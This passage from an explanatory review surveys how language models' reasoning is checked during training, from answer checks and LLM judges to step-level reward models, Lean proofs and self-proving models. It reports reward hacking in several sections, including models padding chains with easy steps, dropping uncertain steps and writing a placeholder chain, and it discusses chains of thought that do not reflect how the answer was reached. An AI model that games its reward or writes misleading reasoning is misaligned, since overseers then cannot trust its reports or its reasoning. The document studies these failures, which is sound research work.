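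One problem shows how the errors changed. A process reflects a point in the $x$-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the $y$-axis. After six rounds the point is at $(-7,-1)$, and the task is to find where it started. The model trained on answers counted each of the three moves as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still correct because two rounds return any point to its start. The model trained on rubrics found this pattern and used it correctly, but made an arithmetic slip while checking its answer. Both solutions count as false positives, though the second contains a complete derivation.

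The improvement is less certain than the headline figures suggest, because Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples used to train the reward model, and judged the final results. The counts of error types also leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, so they include only flaws that the rubric reward could have caught.

People also graded a sample of right answers from both models. They found flaws in 152 of 403 (38%) from the model trained on answers and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the model trained on rubrics. That difference could be due to chance. If both models made the same number of attempts, the rubric reward raised the number of sound solutions from 251 to 304 and left the number of flawed ones almost unchanged. These grades don't separate serious flaws from trivial ones, so the flaws in the rubric-trained model's solutions may still be less serious.

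### How reliable the model judges are

The same human grades show how far to trust Gemini as a judge. Combining the solutions from both models gives these rates:

| Benchmark | Right answers graded | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
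| All | 859 | 35% | 45% |

Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people found flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 that people found sound, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Mang and colleagues report an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.90, but that measures how well Gemini recognized sound solutions, not flawed ones. False alarms matter most where most solutions are sound, which is why Gemini's figure for MATH 500 is more than twice the human one.

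*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that right answers and valid reasoning almost always occurred together on MATH 500, which is hard to reconcile with even the human figure of 14% on that benchmark. The studies used different models and standards. A reader who ignores harmless slips and missing checks will find far fewer false positives than one who counts them.

Earlier model judges were much worse. Mahdavi and colleagues showed five models a set of correct olympiad solutions and a set containing obvious fallacies. o1 accepted 31% of the correct solutions and 39% of the fallacious ones, so training on its verdicts would have favoured bad reasoning. DeepSeek R1 accepted 48% and 43%. When asked to pick the correct solution from a pair with one of each kind, the models succeeded 46% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues found that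 GPT-4o did not satisfactorily detect false positives in a set of 453 solutions.

Judges have improved since, but their reliability depends on the model and on whose work it grades. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human experts graded university-level proofs and gave an overall figure of 67.7%. DeepSeek-V3 came close with 72.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick gave 90.2%. A judge can match the experts' average and still misgrade individual proofs, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. A grader built on OpenAI's o3, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Its error rate was highest on o3's own solutions, at 28.9%. A common mistake was to treat a false claim on which the whole proof depended as a minor omission.

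The line between correct and flawed is also partly a choice. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared model judges with human grades on olympiad proofs marked out of 7. Counting proofs that scored 6 as correct, rather than only those that scored 7, changed the measured accuracy of most judges. Anyone reporting a false-positive rate therefore needs to state which flaws the graders were told to forgive.

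### False positives in stronger models

Most of these rates come from small open models. To see whether larger ones make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every right answer from their 4-billion-parameter model had been a false positive. They gave them to four leading models of September 2025, and people graded one solution from each:

| Model | Right answers | Flawed among those |
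|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with thinking | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

On a question about a long triangle of numbers, Gemini and Claude computed some values, found that one of them repeated, and extended the pattern without proving that it would continue. On another, GPT-5 simplified an equation without checking for a zero denominator. These gaps are much milder than a miracle step. o4-mini's rate may be too high because its solutions were so brief that the graders sometimes couldn't tell whether a step was missing or just unstated.

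The questions were chosen to provoke false positives, so the percentages don't measure how common false positives are on typical problems. GPT-5's percentage is based on 29 right answers, so its true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 4% to 32%.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. It cites earlier work in which models produced right answers about 16 percentage points more often than right reasoning chains, and a report that this gap grew with model size. In its own tests, the gap shrank for the best and largest models. This agrees with GPT-5's lower rate but doesn't show that answer checking caused the improvement, since larger models also differ in their pre-training and other training data.

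### Causal importance and sufficiency

To measure how much a model uses its chains, Yu and colleagues cut them short. They keep only the first $k$ tokens of a chain, make the model answer at that point, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability of that answer after all $T$ tokens. The *causal importance* of the chain is the average difference over all the possible cuts:

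$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T).$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, in this case distributions over whether the model gives that answer. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the answer has a probability of 95% after the full chain but only 10% after a shortened one, the divergence is about 0.62. If the answer already has a probability of 95% after the first token and stays there, causal importance is 0.

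*Sufficiency* measures whether another model can reach the answer from the chain alone. Yu and colleagues delete any explicit statement of the answer from the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise. For example, a chain that writes out each intermediate matrix contains enough to continue without the question, but one that only says to apply the required operations in order does not. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead gave nearly the same results.

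Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so the digit-cancelling chain for 16/64 could score well on both.

### Forty puzzle tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked problems, and measured causal importance and sufficiency before and after. The tasks range from counting letters to solving small Sudoku grids. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only when accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

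Tasks that started with a high score on either measure tended to finish with a high one, with correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on the answer. Rewarding right answers strengthens the model's reliance on its written steps if its good attempts already rely on them, but if the steps make no difference to the answer, the reward doesn't favor reasoning that is clear or that the model actually uses.

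To check whether the chains were needed, Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write chains was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained without them. On tasks where either measure ended high, it was about 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, by the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, Llama 3.2 3B wrote only "reasoning process here" as its chain, copying the placeholder text from its instructions.

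On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, however, RLVR raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. With Qwen2.5-7B, sufficiency generally improved on the puzzles too, though causal importance stayed near zero on some of them. Training on answers therefore doesn't always weaken the connection between the reasoning chain and the answer. It seems to do so mainly when the model can learn the task without writing out any steps, which may be true of many of the puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter model.

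Causal importance can also be low when a chain was useful. Because the measure averages over every token, a chain that settles the answer a tenth of the way through can't score above about 0.1, even if that first tenth was essential. The final score was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Yu and colleagues take scores near zero as a sign that the model had decided before it began to reason, but some of the higher scores in this group could come from a short, necessary calculation followed by a long restatement. The comparison with direct answering is better evidence, because it shows the model could reach similar accuracy without a chain.

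### Two remedies

One remedy was a little supervised training before RLVR. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, asked o3-mini to write step-by-step solutions as if for a student, and fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning without the final answers. After RLVR, the approximate results were:

| Solutions used before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
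|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The base model probably rarely wrote useful chains for these tasks, so RLVR had few to reinforce. A handful of examples made such chains common enough to be reinforced. This is partly distillation, since the method came from o3-mini, and it needs a stronger model or a person to supply good solutions.

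The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added a reward for either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding one usually raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. When the model could barely solve the task before this training, the added reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it carried no new information about how to solve the task.

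A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, since the reader would then have the question in both conditions. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained. Even so, once a model has been trained to raise a score, a high score is weaker evidence of the property it was meant to measure, so an auditor would want to test the model another way.

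### Unused steps in larger models

Experiments on other models suggest that many steps are unnecessary even when the chain as a whole matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the end of the chain. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy.

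*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) places the last influential step later, about 85% of the way through GSM8K chains and 70% to 100% of the way through chains for a logic task. Those chains had only 6 to 16 steps, so fewer steps could follow once the answer was settled. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that the steps with a real effect are often scattered among others that have almost none, so cutting off the end of a chain wouldn't remove all the unused steps. The paper describes the score it uses to measure these effects as a probe, not a definitive test of what happens inside the model.

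*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the widest comparison of frontier models, removed steps one at a time from the reasoning chains of 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, the share was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. The paper concludes that models trained this way do use their steps.

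The difference in tasks may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. The comparison across all 16 models used grade-school word problems and the classification of short texts as positive or negative. A strong general-purpose model may not need any written steps for these, so a low score on them is weak evidence about harder tasks. Removing one step at a time also misses steps that can substitute for each other. If an intermediate result appears twice in a chain, deleting either statement changes nothing, even if the model needs to see the result once.

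o4-mini's results show why the two failures need separate tests. It had the highest score for using its steps, but also the highest false-positive rate among the four models that Mang and colleagues tested. Its short solutions may explain both. With few steps, each one is more likely to be needed, and a reader is more likely to find something missing. There is a further difficulty with closed models. As Mahdavi and colleagues note, OpenAI's models don't show their internal reasoning tokens, so an outside experiment can alter only the steps that users see.

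### What an unused chain leaves open

Even when a model doesn't use its chain, its hidden computation may be sound, as with the earlier program that adds perfectly but prints nonsense. On the puzzle tasks where direct answering worked as well as writing chains, the model may have learned a general procedure or a shortcut, and we can't tell which from its chains. Testing it on new kinds of problems would be more informative.

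An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a step was useless. Suppose a model finishes a calculation and then checks it. If the check finds no error, deleting it leaves the answer the same, even though the model might have corrected itself had the check failed. By the earlier definition, a step is used if the answer would have changed had the step pointed to a different one. Cutting and deleting steps test whether the answer changes without them, which is slightly different. A closer test would be to put a mistake into the calculation and see whether the model's check catches it.

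An unused chain is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, even if the hidden procedure is sound, because the reader isn't seeing the procedure that produced the answer. Anthropic's alignment team has said publicly that a chain can mislead in this way, in a 2025 paper titled *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Mang and colleagues cite it among studies in which models that lean toward a particular answer may write plausible justifications for it.

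## Checks that inspect the steps

People can grade each reasoning step, a second model can learn to grade them, and a proof-checking program can verify steps written in its own formal language. Grades from people or models are only estimates. Because the proof checker applies fixed rules to every inference, it can certify a proof, but only of the exact statement it checks.

### Human labels for each step

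*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared answer-based and step-based training on GSM8K, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step.

To collect step labels, the researchers showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before that mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, which the researchers used to train a *process reward model* that predicts after each step whether the work so far is correct. They also trained an *outcome reward model*, using only answer labels, to predict whether the final answer will be right. At test time, the language model generated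 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-style loop from five worked examples | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| STaR-style loop from five worked examples | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
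| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the loop got about as many answers right as a model trained to imitate human solutions, but its right answers were almost twice as likely to contain a wrong step. These figures are noisy because they come from 200 right answers per model and the annotators often disagreed. The loop's rate of 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

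Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low rate of wrong steps requires step-level feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They count human-written solutions as step-level feedback because these show the model every step, so their conclusion also covers a model that started from human solutions and then trained on its own right answers. That model's rate of wrong steps was only 3.7% when the outcome reward model chose its solutions, so training on answers did not undo what it had learned from the human solutions.

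Although the outcome reward model was trained without step labels, its predictions surprisingly agreed more closely with human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. The result is plausible there because a wrong step in a short arithmetic problem usually makes the answer wrong, so detecting wrong steps is a good way to predict the outcome.

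*Let's Verify Step by Step*, from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Annotators marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers preferred to show annotators solutions that the process reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer, because each contained a mistake the model had missed. To score a whole solution, the reward model multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with 20 steps at 98% each would score 67%.

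The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from more recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the paper adds a fairer test. It uses the large process reward model in place of human annotators to label the same sets of solutions for several smaller reward models. Labelling every step worked best. Labels on whole solutions worked noticeably better when they came from the large reward model than when they came from the answer check, which the paper attributes to the answer check labelling false positives as correct. This result is the evidence behind the paper's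 remark that false positives are the main weakness of final-answer supervision.

None of these tests measured soundness directly. The paper graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% is the share that reached the correct answer. It also didn't train the language model on the step scores, so the model couldn't have learned to exploit them.

### Training against a learned judge

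A reinforcement learning run can involve millions of attempts, far too many for people to label, so developers have to train a judge model to score the steps. They then have to combine each attempt's scores into one reward, and models have learned to exploit each of the obvious formulas.

One option is to average the step scores. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added this average to the answer reward and found that responses grew longer and more filled with repetitive steps, because easy steps raise the average. Llama 3.2 3B trained this way averaged 15.7% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 23.6% when trained with the answer reward alone.

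*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried rewarding the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to leave out any step it wasn't very confident about. This raises the score but produces the jumps in reasoning that a step judge is supposed to prevent.

Multiplying the scores, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* did, also fails as a training reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way. It solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% after ordinary GRPO. On a set of hard problems, the model's responses received an average score of 0.51 from the judge used in training but 0.03 from a different judge. Responses from *VeriGate*'s own method scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively, with almost the same share of right answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the multiplied scores lost much less, scoring 61.0% on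 MATH 500 compared with 61.7% for GRPO.

The judge's training is another source of error. Because human step labels are expensive, many developers estimate the quality of a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Like checking only the final answer, this method can reward an invalid step that leads to the right answer. For example, a pupil who has cancelled the sixes in 16/64 will get 1/4 every time, so the cancelling would earn a perfect score.

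### Using step scores to choose or discount right answers

Ye and colleagues' own method, PROF, uses the average step score only to choose which attempts to train on, not as part of the reward. It generates more attempts than it needs and sorts them by whether their answers are right. If 10 of 16 attempts are right and 8 will be used for training, it keeps the four right attempts with the best average step scores and four wrong ones. GRPO then rewards the answers as usual. Padding could still help an attempt get selected, so PROF also lowers the scores of right attempts with a single step or too many steps.

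PROF raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B across five benchmarks from 49.9% to 51.7%. Its effect on flawed reasoning is harder to judge. Claude, as judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the base model's correct answers. When PROF dropped the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter did only somewhat better than chance. About 18% of the answers it kept still had flawed reasoning.

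Claude found flaws in 6% of correct answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with ordinary GRPO. PROF requires generating extra attempts and running the step judge on every attempt, but Ye and colleagues report that it still outperformed GRPO when both used the same amount of compute.

Ding and colleagues argue that it can be a mistake to remove flawed successes, meaning correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, from the start of training. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward that treated flawed successes as failures, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with ordinary RLVR, but ended up higher. They argue that rewarding flawed successes helps the model learn while it can write few sound solutions, but later reinforces flawed reasoning.

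Their method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with no detected flaw, 0 for a right answer with a flaw, and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the treatment of flawed successes changes as the model improves. Here are the advantages for two groups of 16 attempts:

| Attempts in the group | Sound | Flawed but right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 4 flawed, 10 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
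| 9 sound, 4 flawed, 3 wrong | +0.80 | −0.48 | −1.76 |

Training makes flawed successes more likely while wrong attempts outnumber sound ones, and less likely once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. Nobody has to decide in advance when this switch should happen.

FAPO needs a judge that is both fast and accurate. Ding and colleagues found that many existing judges flagged far too much, including harmless details such as unsimplified fractions. So they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on about 85,000 solutions with right answers, in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had labelled the position of the first error. Because a judge can often guess correctly whether a solution has a flaw, they also penalized it for locating the error incorrectly. If the error in a 10-step solution is at step 4 and the judge names step 7, it loses 0.3 points. Running the judge added less than 20% to the training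 time.

FAPO improved accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, and lowered the share of right answers with flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B both to measure that share and to label the judge's training data, so any type of flaw it fails to detect could be missing from both the labels and the measurement. They also checked solutions by hand and report that this supported the result.

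The two studies got different results on how ordinary RLVR affects the steps. Ding and colleagues found that about 30% of right answers had flawed steps throughout training, while Ye and colleagues found that this share fell from 26% in the base model's outputs to 8% after GRPO. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they used different judges and problems. Neither result is enough to establish how much the answer check alone improves the reasoning.

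VeriGate is meant for a different case, in which GRPO learns nothing because every attempt at a problem is wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems before training and still did on 40% after one pass through the data. VeriGate uses the answer check when a group of attempts contains both right and wrong ones, and step scores only when all the attempts fail. Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, relative to the group average.

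Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12% for their two model sizes, while average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. They also prove that shifting or rescaling all the accumulated scores for a problem has no effect on training, which rules out one way of exploiting the judge. Padding can still work because the credit is a sum, so an attempt that adds well-scored steps raises its credit relative to the others.

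More importantly here, VeriGate does nothing about false positives. If one attempt in a group reaches the right answer through invalid steps, the answer check takes over and gives it full reward. The choice among these methods therefore depends partly on which attempts the step judge can affect. PROF, FAPO and the rubric reward described earlier all apply it to attempts with right answers.

### Verifiers that learn from answers alone

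Step labels would be unnecessary if a verifier could learn to recognize valid steps from answer labels, as the outcome reward model seemed to do on GSM8K. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a verifier on both the right attempts and the wrong ones that STaR discards. The model that writes solutions still learns only from right attempts. The verifier learns by direct preference optimization from pairs that rank a right attempt above a wrong one at the same problem. After training, it chooses among 64 solutions to each new problem.

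After three rounds on Llama 2 models, training that kept the wrong attempts gave accuracy 6 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier methods in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the 70-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K.

However, no pair compares a sound solution with a false positive, so the pairs don't train the verifier to tell them apart. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts reach the right answer and 3 of those are false positives. Pairing each right attempt with each of the 6 wrong ones gives 60 pairs, and 18 of them train the verifier to score a false positive above a wrong attempt. The reported gains are in answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the verifier's scores reflect whether the steps are sound.

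*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, gives conditions under which training on answers should make a verifier inspect the steps. Its verifier reads a problem and a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is right. The reward depends only on that prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a solution claims that zero raised to a huge positive power is 1, because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The verifier writes that the solution applies this rule with the base and exponent swapped. A verifier that detects such errors will predict outcomes better, so GRPO should reinforce detecting them.

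Let $D$ be whether the solution is right, $Y$ the true labels of its steps, $Z$ the verifier's written thoughts, and $E$ what the network has already computed from reading the solution, before it writes anything. If the verifier predicts $D$ wrongly with probability $P_e$, the paper proves that

$$I(Z;Y\mid E)\ \ge\ H(D\mid E)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,E).$$

The left side is the information that the thoughts add about the steps. On the right, $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. The bound is useful only under three conditions:

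- Reading the solution must not already reveal the outcome, or $H(D\mid E)$ will be small. This excludes shortcuts.
- The verifier must predict outcomes accurately.
- The step labels must nearly settle the outcome, so that $H(D\mid Y,E)$ is small.

Suppose half the solutions contain an invalid step, reading alone reveals nothing about the outcome, and the verifier is wrong 5% of the time. If invalid steps always lead to wrong answers, the thoughts must contain at least 0.71 bits about the steps. If a fifth of the flawed solutions reach the right answer anyway, the guarantee falls to about 0.32 bits, so the result is weakened by the same false positives it was meant to help detect. If a shortcut leaves only 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the lower bound is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

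The bound is at most one bit, because $D$ is a yes-or-no fact. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits, because the error could be in any of the ten steps or nowhere. A verifier could satisfy the bound by writing only "this answer is wrong," since that already implies something about the steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the verifier will find the faulty step.

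The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem alone. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none, Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from an F1 score of 60.3 to 85.2 after training on only 3,200 solutions with answer labels. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and o1-mini scored 87.9. A related model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts, but only 0.7 when it gave just the labels.

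Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in the way the conditions predict. It quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. The paper suggests that the model learned to tell that a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps. Gains were also smaller on tasks that involve using tools over many turns, where failure may come from an action the model never took rather than from a visibly invalid step.

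The training signal has a further drawback for false positives, which are solutions that contain invalid steps but reach the right answer. Training labels these solutions "right" and rewards the verifier for approving the outcome, but not for flagging an invalid step. The verifier may still flag one if it learned to do so on other solutions.

### Formal proof in the loop

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every inference follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the stated assumptions and results already proved. Developers can replace the answer check in the training loop with Lean. The model writes many proofs of a formal statement, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model trains on the rest. If Lean works correctly, an accepted proof cannot be a false positive for that statement. A proof that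 relied on digit cancelling would first have to prove that rule, which is impossible because the rule fails for 12/24.

Even with Lean, a training program that looks only for errors would reward incomplete proofs. Lean lets the placeholder `sorry` stand in for a missing part of a proof and reports it with a warning instead of an error.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If someone enters 12/24 = 1/4 without specifying the kind of number, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds the division down. Both sides become 0, so Lean accepts the equation. It would reject the same equation if the numbers were entered as fractions. The proof is valid, but it doesn't support the claim a reader would take from it.

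*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts Lean inside the training loop for logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a proposition is true, false or unknown. Because the puzzles are written in ordinary language, VeriLogic has to translate the facts and rules into formal premises and the question into a formal proposition $P$. The model then writes an argument for each answer. The argument for "true" includes a Lean proof of $P$, and the argument for "false" includes a Lean proof of its negation. The argument for "unknown", that the premises don't settle the question, has no formal proof.

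VeriLogic bases part of its reward on the final answer and format, and applies that part to the whole response. Another part is calculated separately for each argument and depends partly on whether Lean accepts its proof. Training can therefore discourage a failed proof even when the final answer is right, which GRPO with an answer check cannot do. Across six benchmarks, VeriLogic outperformed the strongest competing methods by an average of 1.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model.

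Lean doesn't check whether the premises were translated correctly. If the translated premises contradict each other, it will accept a proof of any proposition and of its negation. A developer could test for this by trying to prove a contradiction from the premises, but a consistent mistranslation would pass. Lean also doesn't check the explanations in ordinary language. VeriLogic rewards agreement between the explanation, the proof and the final answer, but an explanation can agree with both and still be invalid.

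VeriLogic does not certify "Unknown" answers. One way to certify one would be to describe two situations that fit all the premises, with the proposition true in one and false in the other. VeriLogic also uses the model's unproved prediction when the initial proof attempt and three repairs fail. A user therefore needs to know whether each answer is certified.

The distinction would matter just as much in research mathematics. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers written by a model, 60 of them with complete Lean proofs. For those 60, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal theorem and its definitions match the claim in the paper, which is usually much less work than following the proof. For the other 40, someone has to check the whole argument. The 60 proofs don't make those 40 arguments certain, and they may not be a fair sample of the model's work, since the model may have formalized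 the easier results.

### Models that prove each answer

A proof can also take the form of evidence designed for one kind of question. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can support this with the equation

$$7\times 462-3\times 1071=21.$$

A short program checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21.

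*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit et al., 2024) describes self-proving models, which learn to convince a *verifier* that each of their answers is right. The verifier is a fixed program that people have written for the task, and it may ask questions before it decides, as in an *interactive proof*. For example, suppose someone tells a colour-blind checker that two balls have different colours. The checker hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone at random, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who sees different colours can always tell, but if the balls are identical, that person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

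*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) states the two properties such a system needs. *Completeness* means that a prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and *soundness* means that no prover can convince it of a false one. Soundness here is a property of the verifier, not of a chain of thought. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, self-proving models treat these properties differently. For questions $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, one wants

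$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[\text{the model convinces the verifier}]\ge 1-\delta,$$

which is an average that can fall when the questions change. But for every question and every wrong answer, whoever or whatever is arguing for it,

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}]\le s.$$

Unusual questions may therefore lead to more rejected answers, but they can't raise $s$, the limit on the probability of accepting a wrong one. For the divisor check, $s$ is zero because no false claim can pass. When the verifier relies on chance, repeated attempts can make it more likely that a wrong answer passes. If $s$ is one in a thousand, a model that argues for the same wrong answer 1,000 times, with new random questions each time, could have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

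This approach is limited because somebody has to design the verifier, and many questions have no known short, checkable proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers and explores learned ones instead. A learned verifier can cover more subjects, but it makes the guarantee against every prover hard to keep. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model acting as verifier may reject valid arguments or accept flawed ones near the limit of its ability. The paper therefore doesn't claim formal soundness and tests whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

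### Certifying an answer and certifying a model

A verifier can certify an answer without certifying the model that wrote it. Suppose a model can prove only 10% of its answers and the verifier never accepts a wrong one. The model is poor, but anyone can rely on the answers that pass. Another model might be right 99.9% of the time without proving anything. Its users would have good reason to trust a typical answer, but no certificate that any particular answer is correct.

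A certificate also doesn't show how the model reached the output. The model could have memorized the proof, found it by trial and error, or used a method that fails on the next problem. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the certified result, but it does matter if the same model then gives advice that no program can check, because its accepted proofs in one subject are only statistical evidence about its reasoning in another.

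Certifying a model would mean proving a claim about its behaviour on a whole class of inputs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes earlier work on convincing a verifier that a trained model is probably approximately correct, which roughly means that it very probably has a low error rate on a given distribution. Such a proof covers the model, but it concerns average accuracy on that distribution, not the soundness of the model's reasoning. The paper also mentions an approach that gets stronger guarantees by examining a model's internal workings, but says this approach does not yet scale to the models and problems considered there.

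The checks compare as follows:

| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The answer matches the key | An answer key | Every step |
| Human step labels | A reader found no mistake | Skilled work on every solution | Mistakes that readers miss, and whether the model used the steps |
| Learned step judge | The judge rates the steps highly | Labels for training the judge, then a run on every attempt | The judge's errors, which training can exploit |
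| PROF | The answer is right and its steps score well for that group | Extra attempts and a step judge | Flawed answers that score well |
| FAPO | The answer is right and the judge found no flaw | A trained judge and up to 20% more training time | Flaws that the judge misses |
| VeriGate | The same as the answer check, if any attempt is right | A step judge for problems on which every attempt fails | False positives, which keep their full reward |
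| Verifier trained on answers | The solution is likely to have a right answer | Right and wrong attempts with answer labels | Shortcuts to the outcome, and false positives |
| Lean proof | The formal statement follows from its premises | Translation into Lean and a search for a proof | Whether the statement says what was meant, and any reasoning outside Lean |
| Fixed verifier for a self-proving model | This answer is right, within the verifier's error limit | A verifier designed for the task | The model's other answers, and how it found this one |
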